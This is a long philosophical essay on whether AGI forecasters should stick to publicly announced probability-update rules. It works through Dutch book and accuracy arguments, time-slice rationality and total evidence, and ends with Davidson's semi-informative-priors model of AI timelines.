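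Philosophers disagree about what people do when they state a credence. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) contrasts two views. According to descriptivism, people who report a subjective probability are merely describing themselves. According to voluntarism, which Bas van Fraassen defends, they are making a commitment. A descriptivist can therefore excuse the forecaster who misreported 40% as 50%, because they never held the 50% credence. A voluntarist can reply that the forecaster took on the commitment by announcing 50%.

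### Bets that lose whether or not E occurs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee them a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey mentioned only in passing that people who violate the axioms of probability are open to one. Lewis extended the idea to changes of credence over time, and Paul Teller published Lewis's proof in 1973, crediting him. The result, as stated in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), is that anyone who follows an update rule other than conditionalization is exposed to a sure loss in certain natural situations. Philosophers often call such a set of bets a Dutch strategy because some of the bets come later than others.

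Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 50% in H given E, but plans to move only to 35% in H if E is observed. A bookmaker who knows this sells the forecaster three tickets before the test, at prices the forecaster considers fair.

| Ticket | What it pays | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 if a system passes the test and AGI arrives by the date | 16 cents |
| B | 50 cents if no system passes the test | 34 cents |
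| C | 15 cents if a system passes the test | 4.8 cents |

The forecaster pays 54.8 cents in total. If no system passes, ticket B pays 50 cents, the other two pay nothing, and the forecaster loses 4.8 cents.

If a system passes, ticket C pays 15 cents. Ticket A will now pay a dollar if AGI arrives by the date, and the bookmaker offers 35 cents for it. The forecaster puts the probability of that at 35%, so they consider the price fair and sell. They have again received 50 cents in total and lost 4.8 cents. They no longer hold a ticket on AGI, so their loss is the same whether or not it arrives.

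Tickets A and B together cost 50 cents and amount to an even-odds bet on AGI that the bookmaker calls off, with a full refund, if no system passes. The forecaster plans to sell this bet for 35 cents if a system passes, so with these two tickets alone they would lose 15 cents in that case and break even otherwise. Ticket C spreads the loss across both cases. The last trade has to wait until the test result is in. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, calls a similar set of three wagers a diachronic Dutch book because it includes a delayed trade of this kind.

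For each dollar at stake, the sure loss is

P(E) × |P(H | E) − planned credence| = 0.32 × 0.15 = 0.048

A forecaster who planned to ignore the test and stay at 20% would lose 9.6 cents. One who planned to overreact and go to 65% would lose 4.8 cents. In that case, the bookmaker could buy tickets A and B from the forecaster instead, still sell them ticket C, and later sell ticket A back for 65 cents. The formula also fits an example in Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality*, where E has a probability of 50%, the planned credence is ten points too low, and the bettor loses $5 on a stake of $100.

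### What the bookmaker has to know

The bookmaker can't guarantee the forecaster a loss without knowing the plan. Suppose the forecaster buys the three tickets but ends up at 65%. The bookmaker would then have to pay 65 cents to buy back ticket A, and the forecaster would come out 25.2 cents ahead. So someone with no fixed plan, whose credence might land on either side of 50%, doesn't face a sure loss. People can also refuse to bet. Christensen (1996) reports a common complaint about Dutch books in general, that there are no clever bookmakers who know our credences and can force us to bet with them.

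Defenders of the argument usually answer that the loss is a symptom of a conflict in the forecaster's attitudes, which would exist without any bookmaker. Today, the forecaster values a bet on AGI at 50 cents on the dollar if a system passes the test, yet also plans to sell the bet for 35 cents if one does. This is a good reply, but it applies only to someone who already has the plan.

The forecaster can also remove the conflict by changing the plan and going to 50%, or by deciding that 35% was the right conditional credence and announcing that instead. If they announce 35% and change nothing else, conservation of expected evidence requires them to lower their present credence from 20% to 15.2%. Either way, the bookmaker no longer has a sure profit. The Dutch strategy is therefore a reason to make the announcement and the plan agree, but not to choose one figure over the other.

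### Expected accuracy

Forecasters aim to be right, so an argument based on accuracy may seem more relevant to them than one based on money. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove that, under conditions they consider independently plausible, conditionalization is the only update rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility is a score for how good it is to hold particular credences in a particular state of the world, usually based on their accuracy.

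One such measure is squared error. If AGI arrives by the date, a forecast of 35% has an error of (1 − 0.35)², or 0.4225. If it doesn't, the error is 0.35², or 0.1225. Before the test, the forecaster considers these outcomes equally likely given E, so the expected error at 35% is 0.2725. At 50%, the error is 0.25 in both cases. Planning to stop at 35% therefore adds 0.0225 to the error the forecaster should expect if a system passes. In general, the added error is the square of the distance between the planned forecast and the conditional credence, so 50% has the lowest expected error.

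The result depends on the measure being strictly proper, which means that people whose credences obey the laws of probability always expect their own credences to be more accurate than any others. Squared error is strictly proper, but absolute error isn't. Under absolute error, a forecaster whose credence is 20% expects an error of 0.32 if they report 20%, but only 0.2 if they report zero. The condition is reasonable, because a measure that rewards people for reporting what they don't believe seems a poor measure of accuracy.

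Like the Dutch strategy, this is an argument about what to plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* states the theorem in terms of expected accuracy according to the person's original credences. Once the forecaster has moved to 35%, they expect an error of 0.2275 at 35% and 0.25 at 50%. The difference is again 0.0225, but it now favors staying at 35%. Strict propriety guarantees this reversal, so nobody can use the theorem to persuade the forecaster that their new credence is a mistake.

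*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument that tries to reach the day itself. Its author had proposed the argument with Hannes Leitgeb, later gave it up, and has now changed his mind back. On this approach, a person who has learned E chooses new credences by adding up how well each option does across only those possibilities that fit E, weighted by the credences they had before. In the example, the forecaster gives 0.16 to each of the two possibilities in which a system passes. For a new credence q, the weighted error is

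0.16 × (1 − q)² + 0.16 × q²

This is smallest at q = 50%, where it is 0.08, compared with 0.0872 at 35%. The calculation is done after the test, so it applies even to someone who never made a plan, but it still uses the old weights. Using them seems right for a forecaster who has learned the result and not reconsidered anything else. A forecaster who has revised their estimate of how likely a pass would be without AGI no longer has those weights and would need a reason to go back to them.

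Another argument doesn't rely on anyone's expectations. *An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* evaluates a person's present credences together with their plan for updating. If the plan departs from conditionalization, some other pair of credences and plan would be more accurate in total, whatever happened. But the better pair may differ in its present credences as well as its plan. As with the bets, the forecaster learns that their credences and plan don't fit together and has to decide which to change.

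### A change of mind on the day

Suppose the forecaster sincerely intends to move to 50%, but when the test result arrives, they reconsider and 35% seems right. Their original plan was good, so the bookmaker had no bad plan to exploit, and the calculation by Greaves and Wallace gave no reason to fault them beforehand. If they made a mistake, it was abandoning that plan.

Hedden describes a position on which people can permissibly fail to conditionalize because they forget something or have a change of heart, but it would be irrational for them to plan to fail or to be disposed to. Hedden prefers a different view, but this one closely matches what the betting and accuracy arguments establish. On this position, the forecaster is rationally required to make the right plan in 2026 but need not follow it in 2028.

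A defender of the announced rule could object that a sincere plan is pointless if the forecaster can change their mind whenever the evidence comes in, because the plan then places no limit on what they will believe. They could also change their mind in the direction that suits them every time, without planning to. That would be a bad habit, and a forecaster who knew they had it could no longer claim to be disposed to conditionalize. But readers would have to see several such changes to tell this habit from honest second thoughts, and most forecasters announce only a few rules.

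The third premise restricts the argument further, because Gallow states conditionalization for cases in which experience justifies certainty in E and "nothing stronger, and nothing else". News of a test result usually comes with other information, so the announced figure may not apply given everything the forecaster has learned.

### Reflection and the comparison with a promise

In 1984, van Fraassen proposed a principle about the credences that people expect to have. He called it Reflection. If P₀ is a person's credence now and P₁ their credence later, then

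P₀(H | P₁(H) = n) = n

Reflection requires that, on the supposition that you will later have a credence of n in H, your credence in H should be n now. Suppose a forecaster knows that they will be at 35% if a system passes (E) and at about 6% if none does. Learning that they will be at 35% is then the same as learning E, so their present credence in H given E must be 35%, and they can't consistently announce 50%. Under Conditionalization, the forecaster instead keeps the 50% and changes the plan, so that they will move to 50% if a system passes.

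There is a Dutch strategy for Reflection too. Hedden notes that the same bets work if E is the claim that the person will later have the credence in question. But Reflection has clear counterexamples. If you expect to go out drinking tonight and then overestimate how safely you can drive, you shouldn't adopt that opinion now. And if you are eating cereal and expect to be unsure in ten years what you had for breakfast today, that is no reason to be unsure now. Carlsmith's nervous flyer is a similar example.

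van Fraassen (1995) compares most of these examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens, and answers the critics with an argument that doesn't use bets. Others limit the principle to cases in which people expect to remain rational and to lose no evidence. With this limit, Reflection is sensible advice for anyone writing an update rule, but it no longer requires deference to whatever one will think on the day.

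The counterexamples also make the betting argument for conditionalization look less secure. If a Dutch strategy can support a false principle, being vulnerable to one may not show irrationality. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* examines a test that Rachael Briggs designed to separate the good arguments from the bad, and rejects it because its standard for coherence is too strict and it counts some reasonable self-doubt as incoherent. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* suggests a different standard, on which people are incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims in them. The Dutch books for the probability axioms meet this standard, but the one for Reflection doesn't. The paper leaves open whether there is a successful Dutch book for conditionalization. The accuracy argument therefore supports the second premise better, since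 it doesn't assume that a sure loss is a sign of irrationality.

Van Fraassen's defence of Reflection is connected to his voluntarism, the view that stating a credence is like making a promise. If so, a forecaster who says "I will go to 50% if a system passes, but I expect I'll stop at 35%" is like someone who promises to come to lunch and adds that they probably won't. The addition undermines the promise, even though it may be an accurate prediction. This explains what is wrong with announcing a rule that one doesn't expect to follow. If the forecaster has made an explicit promise to an audience, the explanation holds whether or not one accepts voluntarism.

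But a promise to hold a certain credence is odd, because people can't usually decide to believe that something is 50% likely. If the evidence seems to support 35%, publishing 50% to keep one's word would mislead readers. It makes more sense to promise an action, which the forecaster can take whatever they come to believe. For example, they can promise to publish a new figure within a week of the result, next to the one they announced in advance.

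### Time-slice rationality

*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement as synchronic if it concerns how things ought to be at one time, and diachronic if it concerns how they ought to be across time. Conditionalization, as philosophers normally state it, is diachronic because it relates a person's current credences to their earlier ones. Hedden argues that rationality includes no basic diachronic requirements. On his view, what you ought to believe depends on your present mental state, and your past opinions have no more authority over you than a stranger's. Sarah Moss has defended a similar time-slice view.

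Hedden describes Fickle Frank, a physicist who supports four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in a single day without learning anything new. Hedden compares him with a conference in Frankfurt, where physicists support at least a dozen interpretations among them. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't. Hedden thinks this is because Frank has the same evidence all day, while the physicists at the conference have each seen different things. If they shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too. So Hedden doesn't take the contrast to show that people must agree with their past selves in a way that they needn't agree with colleagues.

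One of Hedden's arguments against conditionalization uses a story by Frank Arntzenius. A fair coin toss determines whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memory of the trip, when you arrive, with a false memory of travelling by the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. You are certain of your route on the way, but once you arrive you should be only 50% confident of it, because you would have the same memory in either case. You have learned nothing new on arrival, so conditionalization would leave you certain. Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem, and forecasters who announce rules years ahead will forget some of their reasons.

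Hedden also thinks the Dutch strategy argument begs the question. Suppose two colleagues share a betting account, and one is at 50% on AGI given E while the other is at 35%. A bookmaker can sell the first set of tickets to one of them, buy ticket A back from the other, and take money from their account whatever happens. Neither colleague need be irrational. Hedden compares the earlier and later selves of one person to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to accept the bets they are offered, but both end up worse off than if both had refused. One could object that the prisoners don't care about each other, whereas a forecaster presumably cares about their own future. Hedden answers that the two selves want the same thing but lose money because they disagree about which bets will pay.

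Someone might try to restate the argument without money by saying that the forecaster ought to accept the early bets, ought to accept the later one, and ought not to accept them all. Nobody can satisfy all three requirements. Hedden rejects the third on the grounds that a person can decide only what to do now and can't make their later self's decision. This answer is consistent, but it has the drawback of implying that people do nothing irrational when they make a series of choices they could have foreseen would leave them worse off, as long as each choice made sense at the time.

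Hedden proposes, in place of conditionalization, that there is one rational prior, P, and that anyone with total evidence E should have a credence of P(H | E) in each hypothesis H. If a person always follows this principle and never loses evidence, their credences change exactly as conditionalization requires. So if 50% was the right conditional credence when the forecaster announced it, and they have since learned only that a system passed, Hedden's view also implies that their credence should now be 50%. The reason is that the evidence supports 50%, so the same would be true if they had announced 40%.

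The announcement still has some value on this view. Hedden thinks we should treat our own past beliefs like those of anyone else, and we often have good reason to defer to people who know more than we do. A forecaster who spent a week studying the test in 2026 and remembers little of it in 2028 has something like a report from an expert. If they now lean towards 35% after ten minutes' thought, they should probably move most of the way back to the old figure. But they should give the same weight to an equally careful report by someone else.

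Whether an announced rule binds the forecaster depends largely on whether there is a single rational prior. Hedden's opponents point out that jurors who hear the same testimony, and palaeontologists studying what killed the dinosaurs, can disagree without anyone seeming unreasonable. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background knowledge, and that a person can fall short of ideal rationality without being foolish. But if the evidence after a passed test permits anything from 35% to 50%, a purely synchronic view gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the figure they announced, so they could publish 50% on Monday and 35% on Tuesday with the same evidence. Hedden answers that when considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power conflict, and there is no privileged way of weighing them, people should adopt the whole range instead of choosing a number within it. On that view,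 the forecaster should have announced a range, because announcing exactly 50% went beyond the evidence.

Some philosophers think that plans have more authority than this. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues against Hedden that at least one requirement of rationality extends over time, namely the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. An update rule is usually a partial plan. For example, it might not cover a system that passes the test only on a second attempt. If the article is right, the forecaster has reason to work out what their existing rule implies for that case before starting over. This still doesn't require them to move to 50% if they now think the rule was mistaken.

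### What readers can ask for

The bets and the accuracy calculation apply equally whether a forecaster announces the rule or writes it in a private diary. They show that it is irrational to write down 50% while planning to stop at 35%. If a forecaster plans to be at 50% and then changes their mind, they are rationally required to be at 50% only if the evidence supports that number anyway, or if we add an assumption that time-slice theorists reject.

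A forecaster who publishes a rule and then departs from it owes readers an explanation, whoever is right about time-slices. Some readers may have relied on the published figure, and all of them can see that the new one differs. The argument's premises show what the explanation could be. The forecaster may never have had a credence of 50% in H given E, in which case they misreported it. They may have learned something besides the test result, in which case they should say what it was and how far it moved them. Or they may have learned only the result and changed their mind about what it means, in which case they should say which of their original probabilities they now reject. To reach 35% from 20%, for instance, they could keep the 80% chance of a pass if AGI is coming but raise the chance of a pass if it isn't from 20% to about 37%. Readers can dispute that figure more easily than a statement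 that 35% now feels right.

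## When departing from an announced rule is justified

The argument for being bound by an announced rule assumes that forecasters learn E and nothing else, which seldom happens. A company that announces its system has passed a test usually also reveals which model took it, something about how the developers trained that model, and what it still can't do. The principle of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1950, applies here. As the philosopher Gerhard Schurz states it, a person should condition on all the relevant evidence available to them.

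If the forecaster in the running example learns both E and a further fact F, their credence in H should be P(H | E and F), which may differ from the 50% they announced for E alone. In adopting that credence, they depart from the announcement but still conditionalize on everything they have learned.

Nobody can fully follow the principle of total evidence. *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence* (Suppes, 1966) points out that if we had to estimate how long a personal acquaintance will live, we might find it impossible to list everything we know about him. Someone who reads about AI every day is in the same position. In practice, a forecaster can only look for further facts important enough to change the answer.

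### How a system reached its score

Suppose the test is a set of puzzles, and its developers got a system to pass by training it on a large number of similar puzzles. The forecaster thinks that, among futures in which a system passes, this would happen 30% of the time if AGI is coming by the date and 70% of the time if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for the pass and the training together is

4 × (30% / 70%) ≈ 1.7

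The forecaster's odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.43, so their probability should rise to 30%, not 50%. In the original table, 32 of the hundred futures contained a pass.

| | Trained on similar puzzles | Passed without such training | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the date | 4.8 | 11.2 | 16 |
| No AGI by the date | 11.2 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Credence in AGI | 30% | 70% | 50% |

The announced 50% is the average of 30% and 70%, so it is right only for a forecaster who knows the system passed but not whether its developers trained it on similar puzzles. A forecaster who finds out and goes down to 30% if the developers used similar puzzles must go up to 70% if they didn't, which people who say that a result "doesn't really count" seldom mention.

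How the forecaster learns of E can matter, as well as how E came about. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* illustrates this with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditioning only on the car not being behind door 3 makes doors 1 and 2 equally likely. But the host never opens the contestant's door or the one with the car. He had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If he chooses at random in that case, door 2 is twice as likely as door 1.

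The same reasoning applies when AI companies don't announce every pass. The forecaster in the running example promised to drop to 6% if no system passed. Suppose the deadline goes by with no pass announced, but companies would have kept a quarter of all passes secret whether or not AGI is coming. Outsiders would then see no pass in 8 of the futures with AGI, made up of the 4 with no pass and 4 of the 16 with a pass. They would also see no pass in 68 of the futures without AGI, made up of the 64 with no pass and 4 with a secret one. AGI is coming in 8 of these 76 futures, so the forecaster should drop only to about 11%.

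According to Grünwald and Halpern, people can safely ignore how they came to hear a report only when they were equally likely to receive it in every possible situation in which it is true. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) notes that this condition always holds if the possible reports never overlap and together cover every case. A forecaster can arrange that by choosing a test whose organisers always publish either a pass or a fail.

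Forecasters can't plan for every report they might receive. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, who radios her headquarters. Headquarters replies that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one part of it, and then the radio fails. She could hardly have listed that message in advance among the ones she might receive. Similarly, forecasters often find out only after an AI passes a test that they needed a separate figure for passes that came from training on similar puzzles.

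Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that this is a problem for conditionalization itself. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If a sign tells you so, the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. If you see one coin land heads but can't tell whose it is, the probability is 1/2. The usual reply is that you learned more in the second case and should condition on that too. Yablo grants that this reply can be made to work, but doubts that anyone has, in advance, a credence conditional on a full description of how they will learn something. That doubt seems right for AI forecasts. The forecaster probably chose 30% and 70% after seeing how the system passed, so readers should treat those numbers as new judgements that the original rule does not support.

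### Possibilities nobody had considered

Sometimes the new fact is something the forecaster had never thought of. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split conditionalization into two requirements. A person who learns E must give it a probability of 1 (Certainty) and leave their credences conditional on E unchanged (Rigidity). Both requirements presuppose a fixed list of possibilities, so neither covers a person who discovers that the list was incomplete, which philosophers call awareness growth.

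The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule, called reverse Bayesianism, for revising probabilities when someone becomes aware of a possibility they had not considered. They lower the probabilities of the old possibilities to make room for the new one, keeping the ratios between the old ones the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to AGI by the end of 2039 and 50% to AGI later. They then realise that governments might ban it permanently, and give that a 10% chance. Under reverse Bayesianism, they should now give 45% to each of the original possibilities.

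Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails when the new possibility is itself evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. This new possibility should make an affair seem less likely compared with an ordinary friendship, which changes the ratio between two old possibilities.

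A passed test can be like the visit to the friend's house. A forecaster who could think of no way to pass the test except through general reasoning would have thought a pass unlikely without AGI. If someone then shows them that a company can generate millions of practice puzzles by computer, their credence in AGI by the date should fall relative to their credence in AGI later.

It is less clear how far the probability should fall. Pettigrew writes that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of how credences should change when awareness grows. Some think the ordinary theory still works if people reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the ordinary theory and describes awareness growth as learning to draw finer distinctions. On any of these views, a forecaster who says "I hadn't thought of that" may be justified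 in moving away from 50%, but still has to argue for the new figure.

### Mistakes in the original reasoning

Steele and Stefánsson consider the objection that their examples only show people correcting sloppy reasoning. They answer that a person may have had most of what they needed to reach the conclusion but lacked a link that the new idea supplied. But forecasters also make plain mistakes, and standard probability theory gives them little guidance when they find one. The theory assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, so a person who followed it perfectly would already know everything that follows from their beliefs (an ideal philosophers call logical omniscience) and would never find an error in their own arithmetic.

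Suppose the forecaster had used a chart of past scores to estimate a 20% chance of a pass without AGI. After a system passes, they find that they misread the chart and should have written 40%. The likelihood ratio is then 2 instead of 4, and their updated probability is 33%. They should publish that figure, since the announced rule relied on a misread chart.

A real error changes the rest of the rule too, so an alleged error that matters only for the outcome that happened is suspicious. With the corrected 40%, the forecaster should have dropped to about 8%, not 6%, if no system had passed. They would also have owed their readers both corrections if they had found the mistake a year before the test.

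The mistake may instead be in the starting credence, like Cotra's underestimate of how much computation a dollar could buy. If the forecaster should have started at 10%, they can keep the ratio of 4, and a pass raises their credence to 31%. Both corrections lead to about the same credence, but someone who corrects the starting credence still thinks that a pass is strong evidence.

### Evidence that is less than certain

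A forecaster may also doubt whether E has happened. The company may have marked its own test, or the organisers may still be checking the result. Yablo retells an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which someone looks at a cloth by candlelight. Their probability for green rises from 30% to 70%, while blue falls from 30% to 25% and violet from 40% to 5%, although they haven't become certain of the colour or of any other statement that would explain the change.

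Jeffrey's rule for such cases, known as Jeffrey conditionalization, takes an average of the credences the person would hold if they were certain either way. If q is the forecaster's new probability that a system really passed, then

new credence in H = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not-E)

A forecaster who is 80% sure the pass was real should move to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5.9%, or about 41%. One who publishes 35% is following the announced rule exactly if they think there is a 66% chance that the pass was real. They only need to state that probability, and to raise the forecast to 50% when the organisers confirm the result.

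Jeffrey's rule drops Certainty but keeps Rigidity, so it works only if the forecaster is unsure whether a system passed and has not changed their mind about what a confirmed pass would mean. If they have also learned that the developers trained on similar puzzles, they need the earlier calculation too.

Jeffrey didn't think Rigidity always holds. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes his wider position, that a change of belief can be justified even if it doesn't come from learning something for certain. A radical probabilist can therefore move to 35% on reflection, even if they can't name a fact that explains the change. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of irrationality, since people do reconsider their views. But it would defend 25% or 60% equally well, so it gives readers no reason to accept the new figure.

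### A leaked test

The questions and answers might turn out to have been in the system's training data. If such a leak makes a pass certain, and was equally likely whether or not AGI is coming, the pass is no evidence either way and the forecaster should stay at 20%. They shouldn't drop to 6%, as they would after a failure, because nobody yet knows whether the system could pass an unseen version of the test.

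But leaks are common enough that the forecaster may have allowed for one when they wrote the rule. Suppose they gave it a 10% chance and included it in their figures of 80% and 20%. Without a leak, the chance of a pass must then have been about 78% if AGI is coming and 11% if it isn't, a ratio of 7. So a forecaster who reserves the right to ignore a leaked pass ought to announce that a clean one will take them to 64%. If they stop at 50% even after a clean pass, they are discounting twice for the possibility of a leak.

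### Pretraining stalls while reinforcement learning improves

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict vast amounts of text. They can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a forecaster promised to lengthen their timeline if larger pretraining runs stopped producing better models, and this seems to happen just as reinforcement learning brings large gains.

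*How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* argues that people haven't lengthened their timelines enough in this situation, because if good news about pretraining moved them towards early AGI, bad news should move them back by the same amount. Bad news should move them back, but by conservation of expected evidence, the two moves are equal only if the two outcomes were equally likely. If someone was 80% confident that pretraining would keep working, and its success raised their credence in early AGI by two percentage points, a stall should lower it by eight. People who expected pretraining to keep working should therefore update on a stall by more than the paper proposes, which strengthens its argument that they have updated too little.

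The author also says that people shouldn't fully return to their earlier views, because other sources of progress have turned out better than expected. That can justify departing from the announced rule, and the forecaster can quantify the effect. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and thinks a stall is 30% likely if it will arrive by then and 60% likely if it won't. The stall alone would lower the forecast to 11%. To stay at 20%, the forecaster must think that the gains from reinforcement learning, given the stall, are twice as likely if AGI will arrive by that date as if it won't.

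One could dispute that factor of two. A commenter on the post thinks pretraining only has to produce models good enough for reinforcement learning to turn into automated AI researchers, which would make the factor large. Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to make it small in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He says companies are using reinforcement learning to build in skills one at a time, such as operating a web browser or Excel, and asks why they would bother if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

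The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and treats this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining compared with reinforcement learning. But the comparison would look the same if reinforcement learning had improved and pretraining had got no worse, so it doesn't establish on its own that pretraining has stalled.

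Vladimir Nesov, replying to *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, denied that anyone had yet observed pre-training stall. He estimated that GPT-4.5, which had disappointed people, used only about three times as much computation as some of the recent models they were comparing it with. The systems he expected by 2028 to 2030 would have 120 to 250 times as much computing power as the one used for GPT-4.5. If he is right, a forecaster who said they would lengthen their timeline if pre-training "stalls" can leave it unchanged without departing from that rule, because no stall has been observed. They should have specified how little improvement, from how much computation, would count as a stall.

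### A milestone that seems less impressive afterwards

After Deep Blue, many people felt that winning at chess was weaker evidence of progress toward AGI than they had thought. That feeling can have a good cause, such as learning that the winning method works only on chess. The forecaster can then state the cause, as a fact they learned or an error they found, and work out what follows. If they have only become used to a machine winning, nothing relevant to AGI has changed.

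The forecaster may find it hard to tell these apart, because almost any achievement looks more likely once it has happened. They can check by working out what their new opinion implies about the past. Suppose they now say that a system had a 50% chance of passing the test even without AGI, rather than 20%. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.6, and the pass raises their probability only to 29%. But the new figure also implies that a pass was 56% likely all along, when their announced figures implied 32%. If they had been telling people that no system would pass for years, they can't reasonably call the result unimpressive without also admitting that they forecast AI progress badly.

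### Telling a reason from an excuse

A justified departure should rest on something that wasn't already part of the evidence the rule named. If the rule named a multiple-choice test, the forecaster can't justify a departure after a pass by saying that multiple-choice tests are easy to game, because they knew the format when they chose 50%. They must point to something they left out or weighed wrongly when choosing that figure.

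The forecaster should also have been willing to accept the fact as relevant before knowing the result. This is easy to establish if they said so at the time, as François Chollet did when he said that whether a score on his puzzles would persuade him depended partly on the method behind it. It is harder if nobody had considered the possibility. In that case, the forecaster can describe the fact to someone who hasn't heard whether the system passed, and ask whether it would make a pass more or less significant.

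Finally, forecasters who depart from a rule should apply the same reasoning to evidence for the other side. A long-timeline forecaster who dismisses a pass because the developers trained for the test should also discount a failure if the developers hadn't trained for it. A short-timeline forecaster who excuses a failure because the system lacked the right software tools should ask how much of an earlier success came from such tools. I think this is the most useful test because an outsider can apply it to what the forecaster has already written.

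A biased forecaster can still pass all of these tests by looking for further facts only after unwelcome results. Most results come with many details, some of which make AGI look nearer and some further off. Someone who reports only the details that make it look further off will reach a bad conclusion, even if each reason they give is good. Deciding in advance which details to check after either outcome helps prevent this.

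A longer record can reveal the habit. Across all cases where E occurs, a forecaster's credences after learning the further details should average 50%, as 30% and 70% do in the puzzle example, so the departures should cancel out over time. If upward and downward departures of the same size are equally likely, the probability of eight downward ones in a row is 1 in 256. This is only a rough guide. Rules about AI tend to concern the same few models, so the departures aren't independent, and those caused by corrected errors or new ideas may not cancel out.

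### Whether exceptions make the rule empty

If a forecaster may depart from a rule whenever they find a good enough reason, it is unclear what the rule prevents. Yablo makes a similar complaint about defenders of conditionalization who would apply it only to evidence that carries no hint of how it came to be true. Yablo says they save the rule by claiming that it gives the right advice except when it doesn't.

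Scientists have the same argument about preregistration, the practice of publishing the plan for a study before carrying it out. *Multi-Stage Registration* raises the worry that if researchers could deviate as much as they liked and declare it afterwards, their plans wouldn't stop them from choosing whichever analysis suited them. Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that a statistical test has a known rate of false alarms only if researchers would run it the same way every time. If they may change it in response to the data, the rate is unknown because nobody knows how often they would do so. Rubin concludes that, for judging how demanding a test was, a plan that allows such changes is no more transparent than having no plan.

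Readers likewise don't know how many other details would have led the forecaster to stop short of 50%, so they can't treat the rule as a guarantee. But they can still use it to examine the departure the forecaster made. If the forecaster publishes 35% and cites the AI's training on similar puzzles as the reason, readers can work out that this one fact led the forecaster to cut the odds to 54% of what they would otherwise have been. A reader who thinks the training was irrelevant can put the forecast back to 50%, and one who accepts the figures of 30% and 70% can point out that the forecaster should have gone down to 30%. Without the announced rule, readers would see only a rise from 20% to 35% and would not know that the forecaster had discounted anything.

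This reply depends on forecasters recording what they do, and scientists' experience is not encouraging. *Best Laid Plans* reports that researchers seldom follow their plans perfectly, and that in psychology they mostly leave the deviations out of their papers or report them unsystematically. The record should also show when each change was made. *Multi-Stage Registration* describes an imaginary researcher, Reggie, who drops some data before analysing the rest and reports it honestly, but cannot prove he did so before seeing the results. It recommends registering each change when it is made. Before a system's score comes out, a forecaster could similarly publish their opinion of how the company trained it, if the company has revealed this by then.

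## Forecasting models as published update rules

A forecaster who publishes a model of AI progress states many updates in advance. Anyone can put a new measurement into the model and read off the new forecast, even for a value the forecaster never considered. A published model also makes it easier to see whether a forecast moved only because the measurements changed or because the forecaster changed the rule by altering an equation or a parameter.

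### Counting the years without AGI

In 2021, Tom Davidson published a model that uses almost no information about AI. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the model treats each calendar year since 1956, when the Dartmouth Conference launched the field, as one attempt to build AGI. Every attempt has the same unknown chance p of success, and each year without AGI is evidence that p is small.

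The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After n failed years, it gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next year will succeed. Under this rule, the people at Dartmouth would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson avoids this by choosing a first-trial probability f, the chance of success in the first year. He also chooses a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the chance of success in later years. He uses one virtual success for most of his report.

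With one virtual success, the starting probability density for p is proportional to (1 − p)^(1/f − 2), which has a mean of f. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the two gives (1 − p)^(1/f + n − 2), which is the same density with 1/f + n in place of 1/f. Its mean is therefore

P(AGI next year | n failed years) = 1 / (1/f + n)

To get the probability of AGI within m years, multiply together the chances that each of those years fails and subtract the product from 1. Most terms cancel, which leaves

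P(AGI within m years | n failed years) = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Take f = 1/300 and the 64 failed years from 1957 to 2020. The probability for the next year is 1/364, or 0.27%. For the sixteen years to the end of 2036 it is 16/379, or about 4%, which matches the central estimate that Epoch AI reports for this version of the model. (Epoch AI also gives Davidson's best guess for f as 4%, but the formula would then give 15% by 2036.)

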